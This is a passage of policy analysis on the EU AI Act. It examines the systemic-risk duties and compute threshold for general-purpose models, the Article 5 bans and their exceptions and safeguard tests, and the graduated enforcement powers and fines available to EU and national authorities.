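artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives providers of systemic-risk models four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI among the systemic risks.

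All four duties start together, but how much they require can vary. The law requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and the Commission expects risk measures to be proportionate to the systemic risks. It also allows lighter continuous measures alongside more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. A provider whose model is found to pose little danger should therefore have less to mitigate than one whose model can design weapons, but both must evaluate their models to find out how dangerous they are.

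Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists a Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report among the documents that providers submit under the Code's safety chapter. A provider that prefers another method must explain why that method is adequate and can expect more requests for information. Signing the Code does not add or remove any of the four duties.

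The larger increase in duties comes at the threshold itself. A provider just below 10^25 must document its model, including its test methods and results, and has copyright and transparency duties. None of these duties requires it to look for dangerous capabilities. The increase is larger still for open-source developers who meet certain conditions, because they are exempt from most of the documentation duties below the threshold. Above it, they lose that exemption and must also meet the four safety duties.

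The Act has no intermediate class. If the Commission thought a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP needed incident reporting but nothing else, it could not impose Article 55's reporting duty alone, because designation brings all four duties. This resembles the bias test for the CV organiser, but the result is less severe because the four duties are flexible enough to be fairly light for a low-risk model, and a provider below the threshold may voluntarily sign up to the Code's systemic-risk commitments. The Commission's powers to investigate and correct a model concern remedies and are separate from classification.

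### The case for compute as a first filter

In Recital 111 of the AI Act, EU lawmakers described compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and expected benchmarks and other indicators to supplement it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an early academic defence of compute thresholds, accepted that the link between compute and capability changes over time. It argued that adjustments to a threshold should focus on better algorithms, which change what a given amount of compute can achieve, and should not be made only because hardware has become more efficient. The Act allows the Commission to adjust its threshold for either reason.

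A study for the Commission's research centre, which Lennart Heim also co-authored, makes a more detailed case for using training compute. Compute tends to rise with capability. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to predict text better. A provider can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can partly check it from information about chips and data centres without seeing the model's design. Compute also rises with cost, and the study estimates that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, so the threshold excludes most small developers.

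Benchmarks measure capability more directly than training compute does, but nobody can run them before the model exists, and a provider can deliberately train or prompt a model to score poorly. Spending thresholds need a rule for whether costs such as salaries and failed experiments count, and they need regular updates as computing gets cheaper. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute is the best available proxy before deployment, and they recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

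This argument supports using training compute as a first filter much better than it supports using it as a final classification. Compute can be measured early and fairly easily, which helps the Commission decide which models to examine, and mistakes at that stage matter less if a later step can correct them. Under the Act, providers can rebut the classification of a model that the threshold wrongly includes, and the Commission can designate a model that it wrongly leaves out. How many mistakes these steps correct depends on how often providers and the Commission use them.

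### The case against compute

The best-known critique is machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker's 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Erben and colleagues summarise it as arguing that the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Hooker also objected that neither the EU's threshold nor the one in a US executive order had a clear scientific justification, that training compute doesn't reflect the effects of better data and techniques, and that a fixed number soon goes out of date.

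Erben and colleagues concede that more efficient training will let smaller models reach abilities that used to need more compute, but they reply that the Commission can designate those models individually. This is legally sound, but it means a lot of work for the Commission, which must find the models and justify each decision. The scientific panel that can alert it held its first meeting only shortly before August 2026. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note also set aside further work on the systemic-risk criteria for the year. The existing criteria still apply, but providers will have to work without a more precise version.

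A newer difficulty is that the 10^25 threshold doesn't count any of the computing a model uses to answer customers after training. Many models now answer better if they reason for longer or try several solutions and choose one, and even a relatively small model can improve a lot this way. Erben and colleagues consider this computing outside the scope of a threshold for developers because it happens downstream. That is reasonable when the customer decides how long the model reasons. It is less convincing when the developer sells the model with long reasoning built in, since the developer then knows about the extra capability and profits from it.

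A similar problem arises with post-training, the work that follows the main run, such as rewarding a model for solving problems correctly. It counts towards the total, but it can add a lot of capability for little compute. The study estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model at this stage. If developers mostly improved old models in this way, capabilities could rise while compute hardly increased, and the study acknowledges that compute thresholds would then stop working as an early warning. It reports no sign of this in 2025.

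The think tank CERRE (2025) objects on principle to what it calls "unidimensional" thresholds. The Act originally regulated AI systems by their context of use, whatever the technology, and CERRE regards compute thresholds as a significant shift from that approach. The objection has some force, because a number chosen for one way of building models may work poorly for the next. But a model that thousands of businesses build on has no single context of use, so lawmakers needed another way to identify it.

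### How many models are above the line?

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but no reliable current count seems to be available, and forecasts vary widely. Erben and colleagues projected the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007. In April 2026, the journalist Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

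If tens of models exceed the threshold, the Commission could plausibly examine each with some care, but if hundreds do, the threshold would no longer help it decide which to examine first. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because the current one also catches previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that rate continued, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only about a year and a half of growth.

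Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on local companies. This industrial motive does not show that the models concerned are safe. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, but it had not committed to a change by April, and the threshold was still 10^25 when the Omnibus took effect in July.

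### A capability test that moves with the frontier

More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, since models now need less compute to reach the same abilities, while the growing number of models is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues suggest that the right choice depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to give early warning of new abilities has to rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as that ability requires less compute.

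The Act's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, which favours early warning. The European Commission confirms that the required level of capability is not fixed and expects it to change as models improve. A model could therefore stop qualifying because its competitors had overtaken it, even though it could still do everything that had made it a systemic risk.

Two equally capable models released two years apart can carry different duties. The first may be among the best in the world when its provider notifies the Commission, which puts it in the systemic-risk class. By the time the second is released, better models exist, and its provider can argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities. If that argument succeeds, and both models could help someone plan a biological attack, Article 55 requires only the first provider to assess and mitigate that risk.

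Raising the threshold could produce the same result for models already in the class. If it rose to 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B would lose the presumption, though its capabilities would be the same and anyone who had downloaded it could still use it as before.

One defence of the definition is that, as Erben and colleagues note, a once-risky model may become less dangerous as people build protections, some with the help of newer models. This may be true of cyberattacks, where defenders can use better AI to find and repair weaknesses. It is harder to assume for biological weapons, because vaccines and hospital capacity do not improve every time a company releases a model. The definition compares models only with one another and does not distinguish between these risks.

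The Commission could respond by designating an older model under Annex XIII, whose criteria include reach and autonomy. But designation also requires capabilities or impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models, and an older model with few users might have neither.

The capability standard in the definition rises with each generation of models, but for now the compute threshold remains at 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption catches more and more models that are no longer close to the frontier. Their providers have increasingly good grounds for rebuttal. As more of them try to rebut the presumption, the Commission has to make more of the case-by-case decisions that the numerical threshold was meant to avoid.

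## How much room does a ban leave for lesser measures?

A provider can sell a systemic-risk model if it meets the extra duties. Article 5 of the AI Act offers no such bargain. It lists practices that no amount of testing, documentation or human oversight can make lawful. The list has ten items now that the two from the Digital Omnibus apply. (The Commission's count of nine probably combines the two new ones.)

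Most items contain a condition or an exception that someone has to interpret. The table draws on the overview in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) and, for the last two rows, on the amendment itself.

| Prohibited practice | Where judgment comes in |
|---|---|
| Manipulation or deception | Is "significant harm" the result, or reasonably likely? |
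| Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | The same harm test |
| Social scoring | Is the resulting treatment out of context, unjustified or disproportionate? |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Does the prediction rest solely on profiling or personality traits? |
| Scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | Is the scraping untargeted? |
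| Emotion recognition at work or in education | Is the purpose medical or safety-related? |
| Inferring race, political opinions, sexual orientation and similar traits from biometric data | Is the system only labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data? |
| Live face recognition, or similar remote identification, by police in public places | Does the search fit one of the exceptions, and is there an authorisation? |
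| Realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent | For general tools, are the safeguards adequate? |
| Child sexual abuse material | The same safeguard test, and whether national law provides a defence |

Article 5 has no equivalent of the conformity assessment that high-risk systems go through before sale. Contractual restrictions do not lift the ban either, so an employer that uses software to read its staff's emotions breaks it even if the supplier's terms forbid that use. Developers who release a system under an open-source licence are exempt from much of the Act, but not from Article 5.

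The list of bans in Article 5 is also harder to change than the high-risk list, which the Commission can extend itself. The Commission must review the bans every year, but only new legislation can change them, as the first review confirms (European Commission, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough and marked the idea for monitoring.

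### Definitions, exceptions and authorisations

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices* follows the European Commission in requiring a case-by-case assessment under Article 5. For example, the two manipulation bans apply only if a system distorts someone's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. A scammer's deepfake of a family member could meet that test, but only if the financial harm is significant, and the Commission is waiting to see how member states interpret "significant". The Commission's guidelines also separate manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) points out that the guidelines could be read as permitting even manipulation that people are not conscious of, if it is meant to benefit them.

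The rules that apply to a system that narrowly escapes a ban depend on the ban. The Commission thinks the most harmful self-help chatbots, which offer emotional support without being medical devices, may fall under the manipulation bans, but most of the others fit no entry on the high-risk list. If a chatbot's harm is just short of "significant", its provider may therefore have to do little under the Act beyond disclosing that it is an AI system. The Act has no intermediate duty to test such a chatbot or monitor its effects. This comes close to foreclosing lesser measures, though because of a gap in the high-risk list rather than the ban itself. Data protection law and the EU's rules for online platforms may fill part of the gap.

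According to the European Commission, most systems that benefit from an exception to a ban are high-risk, so they still have to meet other requirements. For example, from December 2027, providers of emotion recognition for workplace safety will have to manage its risks, and users will have to oversee it. Until then, an employer using the exception must tell workers that the system is operating and comply with data protection and labour law, but the Act requires little else. For a year, the difference between a banned system and an excepted one will be much greater than lawmakers originally planned.

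The ban on live face recognition by police leaves room for lesser measures in another way, because in a country that allows all its exceptions it works more like a licensing scheme. The ban applies only to use, so companies may sell the technology. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to find suspects of listed offences. A national law must first permit such uses, and each country can allow all of them, some or none. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and notify the authorities of every use.

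### Emotion recognition at work

The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes. Recital 44 of the Act justifies the ban mainly by the weak scientific basis of such systems and the imbalance of power between employers and workers. Both are also reasons to doubt lesser measures, because human oversight helps little if the tool cannot tell anger from concentration, and workers who fear for their jobs cannot freely refuse to be monitored.

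Whether the ban applies depends mainly on what the system infers, from which data, about whom and where. The data must be biometric, as Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) emphasises. The ban therefore covers software that infers frustration from how an employee types, while CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists inferring emotions from written text as outside it. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions, so an employer may use AI to warn a tired driver or pilot, an example given in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

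A call centre may use software to detect anger in customers' voices, but not in its employees' voices. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* adds that the company must not track its employees' emotions while it tracks the customers'. Since every call includes both voices, the same software can be legal or banned depending on which audio channel it processes.

The ban applies regardless of how intrusive the system is. If an employer wants to measure frustration in one meeting a week, with everyone's consent, and deletes the recordings the same day, the ban applies just as it would to constant webcam surveillance, because the only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. The ban therefore also prevents any benefits the milder system might have had. But an employer can usually tell whether a system is banned without estimating its harm, and an authority does not have to argue about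 whether consent was genuine.

The ban's limits are less clear for a provider that sells a general emotion-recognition tool and cannot see where customers use it. The European Commission expects such a provider to exclude banned uses in its terms, give suitable instructions and act if it learns of misuse.

Some respondents to a Commission consultation wanted the ban to cover other sensitive settings, such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of evidence that high-risk status would fail to protect people's rights. Preferring the lesser measure is sensible in principle, but the high-risk duties did not apply yet, so nobody could have had evidence of how well they worked.

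### Intimate images and the safeguard test

The 2026 bans on intimate material made without consent and on child sexual abuse material treat users and providers differently. Users break the bans only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Providers break them if their system is intended to produce it, or if such output is foreseeable and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under Article 5(1a) of the European Union's amended AI Act, this second test is met only if the system can produce the material without significant technical modification. To be adequate, safeguards must both reliably prevent such output and correct misuse that people observe or report.

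Four invented cases show how the test should work.

| Case | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|
| An app made to undress people in photos without their consent | Ban applies | Ban applies |
| A general image generator that readily makes such pictures and has almost no filters | Ban applies | Ban applies only to those who use it for this purpose |
| The same generator with adequate safeguards, which one user manages to bypass | No breach, if the provider takes adequate corrective measures | Ban applies |
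| An open model that can make such pictures only after substantial retraining | Probably no breach by the original developer | Ban applies to those who make the pictures |

The exemption for private users does not help offenders, because the Commission's guidelines say that criminal activity cannot count as purely personal.

An image generator can avoid the ban if it has safeguards, whereas a model stays in the systemic-risk class whatever safeguards it has. For general tools, the ban is therefore largely a duty to install safeguards, backed by the Act's highest fines. Lawmakers mention several possible measures: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Under the non-binding 2025 guidelines, chatbot providers were already expected to build in "effective and verifiable" measures against foreseeable manipulation.

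Without such a standard, lawmakers would have had to choose between two flawed bright-line rules. A ban on apps intended for the purpose would be easy to evade, because a developer could relabel its product as a photo editor. A ban on every system capable of producing the material would also cover many ordinary image generators. The standard bans a general-purpose tool only if it is badly protected against such use.

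The drawback is that a provider cannot be sure in advance that its product is legal. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, and neither gives a figure. Under the recital, adequacy also depends on the state of the art, so a filter that is good enough today may be inadequate in a year even if the product has not changed. Reasonable measures depend in part on how the developer releases the system, so it is unclear how much an open-source developer must do when it cannot monitor users or withdraw copies.

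Testing the safeguards raises a further problem, because testers may have to try to make a system produce child sexual abuse material to check that it will not. The amendment allows for such testing where national law recognises a defence, so a provider's freedom to check its own compliance may vary by country.

A provider whose filters fall slightly short breaks the same ban as the maker of a "nudifier" app. An authority can take the difference into account when it chooses a penalty, but the law has no milder category for the provider's conduct. Lawmakers could have created one by making the safeguards an ordinary duty for image generators and keeping the ban for purpose-built apps and deliberate users. That would have better reflected the difference in blame, but it might have given large companies less reason to act quickly.

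### Do severe consequences lead officials to read bans narrowly?

Critics of all-or-nothing rules argue that a ban's severity can make it less effective. Suppose an authority finds a practice that does moderate harm and arguably falls under a ban. If the ban applies, the company must stop the practice altogether and risks a very large fine. An official who finds that excessive has a reason to interpret the wording so that the case falls outside it. If this happens often enough, a ban that looks strict on paper covers very little. A US ban on cancer-causing food additives is an older test of this concern.

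The Commission's February 2025 guidelines contain a version of this reasoning. They state that the scope of the bans "should be interpreted narrowly" because violations of Article 5 interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines. This is good evidence that severity can influence interpretation, but a general principle in a non-binding text need not decide any particular case.

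Elsewhere the guidelines are less cautious. They define the "use" of a system broadly enough to include misuse that nobody could have foreseen, and they extend "workplace" to shops, cars and temporary sites. Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, reports that under the guidelines the exclusions from the Act should also be interpreted narrowly, which extends the bans. For example, a city that tests face recognition on volunteers in the street cannot rely on the exclusion for research. The law firm Paul, Weiss concludes in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* that the Commission interprets the bans broadly and tries to prevent circumvention. Because the guidelines support opposite conclusions, the argument from severity explains only part of the guidelines.

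In its 2026 review, the European Commission decided that the existing manipulation bans did not cover intimate deepfakes, because the systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The bans apply only when someone's behaviour is distorted, so the decision can be explained without assuming that the Commission read them narrowly for fear of the consequences. Article 5's closed list of bans caused the gap, and only new legislation could close it within that article.

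Enforcement so far cannot show how much room a ban leaves for lesser measures. According to the Commission, the rules for enforcing the original bans did not apply until August 2026, eighteen months after the bans did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* instead gives August 2025, when the Act's provisions on fines took effect. Many countries were not ready by then. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline for designating national contact points, the Commission's list of them covered only eight of the 27 member states.

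No authority seems to have announced a fine under Article 5, and any case opened since August would probably still be in progress. The lack of fines is therefore only weak evidence that authorities are avoiding the bans, and it is not evidence that companies are complying. The Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents reported from January 2024 to May 2025 and found some that the existing bans appeared to cover, including emotion recognition at work. Many of the incidents happened outside Europe and the descriptions are short, so the data do not show how many violations occurred in the EU.

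When cases arrive, authorities may feel less pressure to read the bans narrowly than critics expect, because national penalties can include a warning for any infringement. An authority that can respond mildly to a minor breach has less reason to deny that the breach occurred. But the company would still have to end the practice, which may matter more than the fine if the product is useful.

### Should some practices be beyond negotiation?

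Defenders of Article 5 reply that a ban is meant to leave no room for lesser measures. The Commission says these practices violate fundamental rights "by their inherent nature". If that is correct, good documentation could not make any amount of social scoring acceptable, and the same would be true of the practices that campaigners want to outlaw through international red lines. A firm rule also means that the authority does not have to negotiate over safeguards with companies that know far more than it does about their products.

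EU lawmakers took this view of the 2026 bans. They described non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, mainly against women, and warned that AI enables such abuse "at scale". They feared that synthetic child abuse material would normalise violence against children. They also wanted the law's requirements to be clear to providers and users. Criminal law already covers some of this conduct, but it mostly applies after the harm is done, whereas Article 5 can keep a tool off the market.

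Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces the new bans to the positions that the Council and the Parliament adopted in March 2026. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus did not include them. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland supported a new ban but asked for careful drafting, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Finland objected that adding bans would make the law less predictable and delay the rest of the package. The package still passed before August, so the delay was manageable. Finland's concern about predictability is stronger, because so much now depends on the word "adequate".

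The case for an absolute rule is strongest when the banned product has almost no legitimate use. An app that undresses strangers has no benefits that a milder rule could preserve, and the ban doesn't cover the same app with proof of consent. Emotion recognition is a harder case. The guidelines mention an autistic person who uses such a system privately, which is allowed. To use it in meetings at work, that person would have to rely on the medical exception, and an employee who found it helpful for any other reason would have no exception.

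Lawmakers treated even the 2026 bans as partly negotiable. They justified the restrictions on free expression and business by calling the bans "closely tailored", and cited the safeguard test as one reason. They kept the absolute rule for purpose-built systems and deliberate users, but allowed the general tools that most people use to be judged by degree.

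## What can EU authorities order on each side of a line?

When an authority finds a breach, it has to choose a response. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described an influential way of choosing in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at its base, and most cases should end near that level. If a company does not comply, the regulator issues a warning, then imposes penalties, and at the top it excludes the company from the market, for example by revoking a licence.

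The mild steps work because the company expects severe ones to follow. But a regulator that has only a severe sanction can fail to get small faults repaired, because companies doubt it will use the sanction. Suppose a repair would cost a company €1 million and a recall would cost it €50 million, but the company puts the chance of a recall for such a small fault at 1%. The expected cost of leaving the fault alone is €500,000, which is less than the cost of the repair, so the company does nothing. If the regulator could instead impose a €4 million fine, and the company thought this 50% likely, the expected cost would rise to €2 million and the repair would be worthwhile.

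By this standard, an authority needs both mild measures and severe ones it can credibly threaten to use. The table shows how much the main powers in the amended AI Act depend on classification.

| Provision | What authorities can do | Does it depend on classification? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 79 | Evaluate an AI system that presents a risk and, if it breaks the Act, order correction, withdrawal or recall | Evaluation does not. Orders do indirectly, because most duties depend on the class |
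| Article 80 | Order full compliance if a provider wrongly claimed an exemption | Yes, the system must turn out to be high-risk |
| Article 82 | Order measures against a risk that remains even though the system complies | Yes, high-risk systems only |
| Articles 75a to 75c | Inspect, accept binding commitments, order a fix, impose daily penalties (AI Office only) | Not on high-risk status, but on who built the system or which platform it is part of |
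| Articles 91 and 92 | Demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate it | Compliance checks do not. Systemic-risk investigations do |
| Article 93 | Request compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Partly, since binding commitments are only for systemic-risk models |
| Article 99 | Fine companies over AI systems | The maximum depends on the duty broken and is highest for bans |
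| Article 101 | Fine providers of general-purpose models | No, the maximum is the same for all of them |

### Can Article 79 reach a system that is not high-risk?

Article 79 of the EU AI Act requires a national market surveillance authority to evaluate an AI system if the authority has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording covers any AI system, so if the CV organiser from the earlier sections misread foreign degrees, an authority could evaluate it and the provider would have to cooperate.

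However, the authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, and it can use the article to require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system only if it finds a breach. The company then has at most 15 working days to act. If the company does not do enough, the authority must restrict the system or remove it from the national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice.

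Article 79 therefore lets authorities investigate systems outside the high-risk class, but they can give orders only about those that breach a duty in the Act. The EU AI Act's *Recital 157* describes a narrower procedure, covering high-risk systems, banned systems and systems that breach the transparency rules. A recital cannot override an article, and the difference matters little in practice because other systems have few duties to breach. An authority could order the CV organiser's provider to write a missing exemption assessment, but not to test how the tool reads degrees.

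The EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019 lets authorities act against products that could endanger users' health or safety, and the AI Act extends it to AI systems. An authority might therefore try to use it against a dangerous system that complies with the AI Act and is not high-risk. The provider could reply that lawmakers would hardly have needed Article 82 if this power already existed. Even if the authority were right, the power would not help job applicants, whose health and safety are not at stake.

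### Wrong classifications and remaining risks

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 80*, an authority that doubts an exemption evaluates the classification and, if the system is in fact high-risk, must require the provider to bring it into full compliance. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements faces a fine, while one that made an honest mistake faces a fine under this article only if it misses the compliance deadline.

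This makes the penalty graduated but not the duties, which all still apply however long the deadline is. Article 80 covers only providers that relied on one of the four exemptions. If a provider claims that its product was never on the high-risk list, the authority would have to use Article 79 and show that the product breaks the high-risk rules.

Article 82 gives authorities a more precise power. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, it applies when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. After consulting the national body that protects fundamental rights, the authority must require appropriate measures to remove that risk. The Commission later decides whether the measures were justified.

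Suppose a CV-ranking tool meets every requirement but gives low scores to people who took long parental leave. An authority could order the provider to correct that fault without proving a breach. If the CV organiser hid the same people from recruiters' searches, the authority could not order a correction, because Article 82 does not cover exempt systems. The AI Act thus contains an intermediate measure but forecloses it because of the system's classification, whatever other laws may allow.

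Lawmakers may have set this limit because a power to order changes to any lawful software would leave its makers with little certainty, while providers of high-risk systems at least know they are under close supervision. But that reasoning depends on the high-risk class containing nearly all the systems that could do serious harm, and the borderline recruitment tools make that doubtful.

### What the postponement does to these powers

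The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk classification and duties but not Articles 79 to 82, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Articles 80 and 82 have no effect yet, because no system on the Annex III list can legally be high-risk before 2 December 2027. Until then, no provider can have wrongly claimed an exemption, and no high-risk system can present a remaining risk. For AI in regulated products, Article 82 will have no effect until 2 August 2028.

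Article 79 is already useful against banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules. If an authority finds in early 2027 that a ranking tool discriminates against women, it can evaluate the tool under the AI Act. But it will probably find that the provider has broken no duty, which temporarily puts the tool in the same position as the CV organiser.

Most unchanged systems from before the start date are exempt from the high-risk duties. Read literally, the amended Article 111 of the European Union's AI Act excludes them from the whole Act except its bans. On that reading, an authority could use Article 82 to order a fix for a ranking tool launched in 2028, but not for an unchanged one from 2026 with the same fault.

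### The AI Office's longer list of steps

The Omnibus gave the AI Office a more detailed set of powers over the AI systems it supervises, such as those that developers build on their own models. In rising order of severity, the AI Office can:

1. Send a simple request for information. The company may decline, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer.
2. Demand information by formal decision, order access to the system, inspect business premises and seal records.
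3. Open an investigation and discuss possible solutions. If the company offers commitments that would bring it into compliance, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case.
4. Send preliminary findings, then formally establish a breach and order the company to end it by a set date.
5. Impose fines and daily penalties, or withdraw or recall the system.

Daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that is up to €500,000 a day. The AI Office must also publish its decisions with the company's name, and it can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules.

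This is close to the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Commitments are especially useful because a company can propose a cheaper solution than the regulator would have thought of, and the AI Office can reopen the case if the company breaks them.

None of these steps requires the system to be high-risk, but an investigation requires reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and commitments must serve to ensure compliance with the Act. The AI Office therefore has a full range of remedies for systems that are not high-risk, but very few duties to enforce with them. For example, if a model's own developer sold the CV organiser, the Office could not obtain a binding promise to test it for bias, because no provision requires the test.

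The Act creates this commitment procedure only for the AI Office. A national authority that supervises a start-up's ranking tool would need a basis in other law to use a similar procedure. How gradually an authority can respond therefore depends partly on who developed the underlying model, which is a weak indicator of how dangerous the ranking tool is.

### Orders to providers of general-purpose models

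For models, as opposed to the systems built on them, *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from the provider of any general-purpose model. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. If the documents are not enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance, but it can investigate systemic risks only in models classed as posing systemic risk. A warning from the scientific panel can start such an investigation.

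The European Commission's *Article 93* lists the measures that may follow. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with the basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are worded as requests, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine under Article 101. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding.

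Below the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission therefore has the most severe step on paper, withdrawal or recall, but lacks a milder one. If a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP proves unexpectedly good at cyberattacks and its provider offers to add filters, the Commission cannot make the offer binding under Article 93, because the model is not in the systemic-risk class. Yet the article does not limit withdrawal or recall to that class and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate".

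The gap is probably less serious than the wording suggests. A provider could challenge a recall as disproportionate if a filter would have been enough. The Commission could also designate the model as systemic-risk first, which would make binding commitments available. But designation would impose all four systemic-risk duties, even if the Commission wanted only a commitment about filters.

The threat of severe steps must also be credible, and the AI Office's size limits how many cases it can pursue. Before the Office's powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people there worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources"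 but leaves the amount to the EU budget. With few staff, the Office may still manage one or two prominent cases, but smaller providers could reasonably doubt that it would get to them.

### How the fines vary

Article 99 caps fines for breaches involving AI systems at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. The cap is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. Authorities set the actual amount based on factors such as the seriousness and duration of the breach, so fines are graduated up to the cap.

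The Omnibus extended the lower figure to small mid-caps, companies just above medium size, but not for banned practices. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaking a high-risk duty fell from €15 million to €3 million, while the maximum for a banned practice is still €35 million. The gap between these two maximums could matter to the maker of an image generator, whose product may be lawful or banned depending on whether its filters are "adequate".

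The AI Office can also fine companies for breaches that the EU's list for the middle tier does not mention. Once the high-risk rules apply, it could fine the maker of an exempt tool under its supervision up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for failing to write down why the tool is exempt. National law would set the penalty for the same failure by a start-up under national supervision.

Article 101 sets a single maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, which WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives as the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover. The same maximum applies whether a provider neglects its copyright policy or fails to assess a systemic risk. Crossing the compute threshold therefore adds duties that a provider can breach but doesn't raise the maximum fine.

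### What other laws allow below the line

Some other EU laws allow measures that the AI Act does not. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, authorities can order warnings, repairs, withdrawals or recalls for consumer products. The AI Act's recitals call this regulation a safety net for AI systems related to products that are not high-risk. A talking toy whose AI is not high-risk could therefore still be recalled if it gave children dangerous advice. Authorities cannot use the regulation against unfair hiring software, because it concerns health and safety.

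Data protection law gives regulators more options for the CV organiser. They can warn or reprimand a company, order it to change how it handles personal data, ban the processing, or impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. These powers form a nearly complete enforcement pyramid and don't depend on whether a system is high-risk. Since personal data must be accurate, a regulator could order an employer to correct records in which the organiser had misread a degree. But the order would normally bind the employer, so the software's maker might not have to fix the tool for everyone else.

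Equality law applies too, but enforcing it requires evidence. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies can obtain documents that companies keep under the AI Act through the market surveillance authority. For a ranking tool, these will eventually include technical documentation and details of the data, while the exempt organiser may have little more than the short assessment of why it is exempt. The classification therefore affects how easily an equality body can prove discrimination.

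Very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened an investigation of X over non-consensual intimate images and its Grok tool in January 2026, months before lawmakers adopted the AI Act's ban on such images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus recitals now make the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point for assessing AI within these services. But the Commission can use information from an investigation under one law under the other only if the company agrees, so it may have to collect the same evidence twice.

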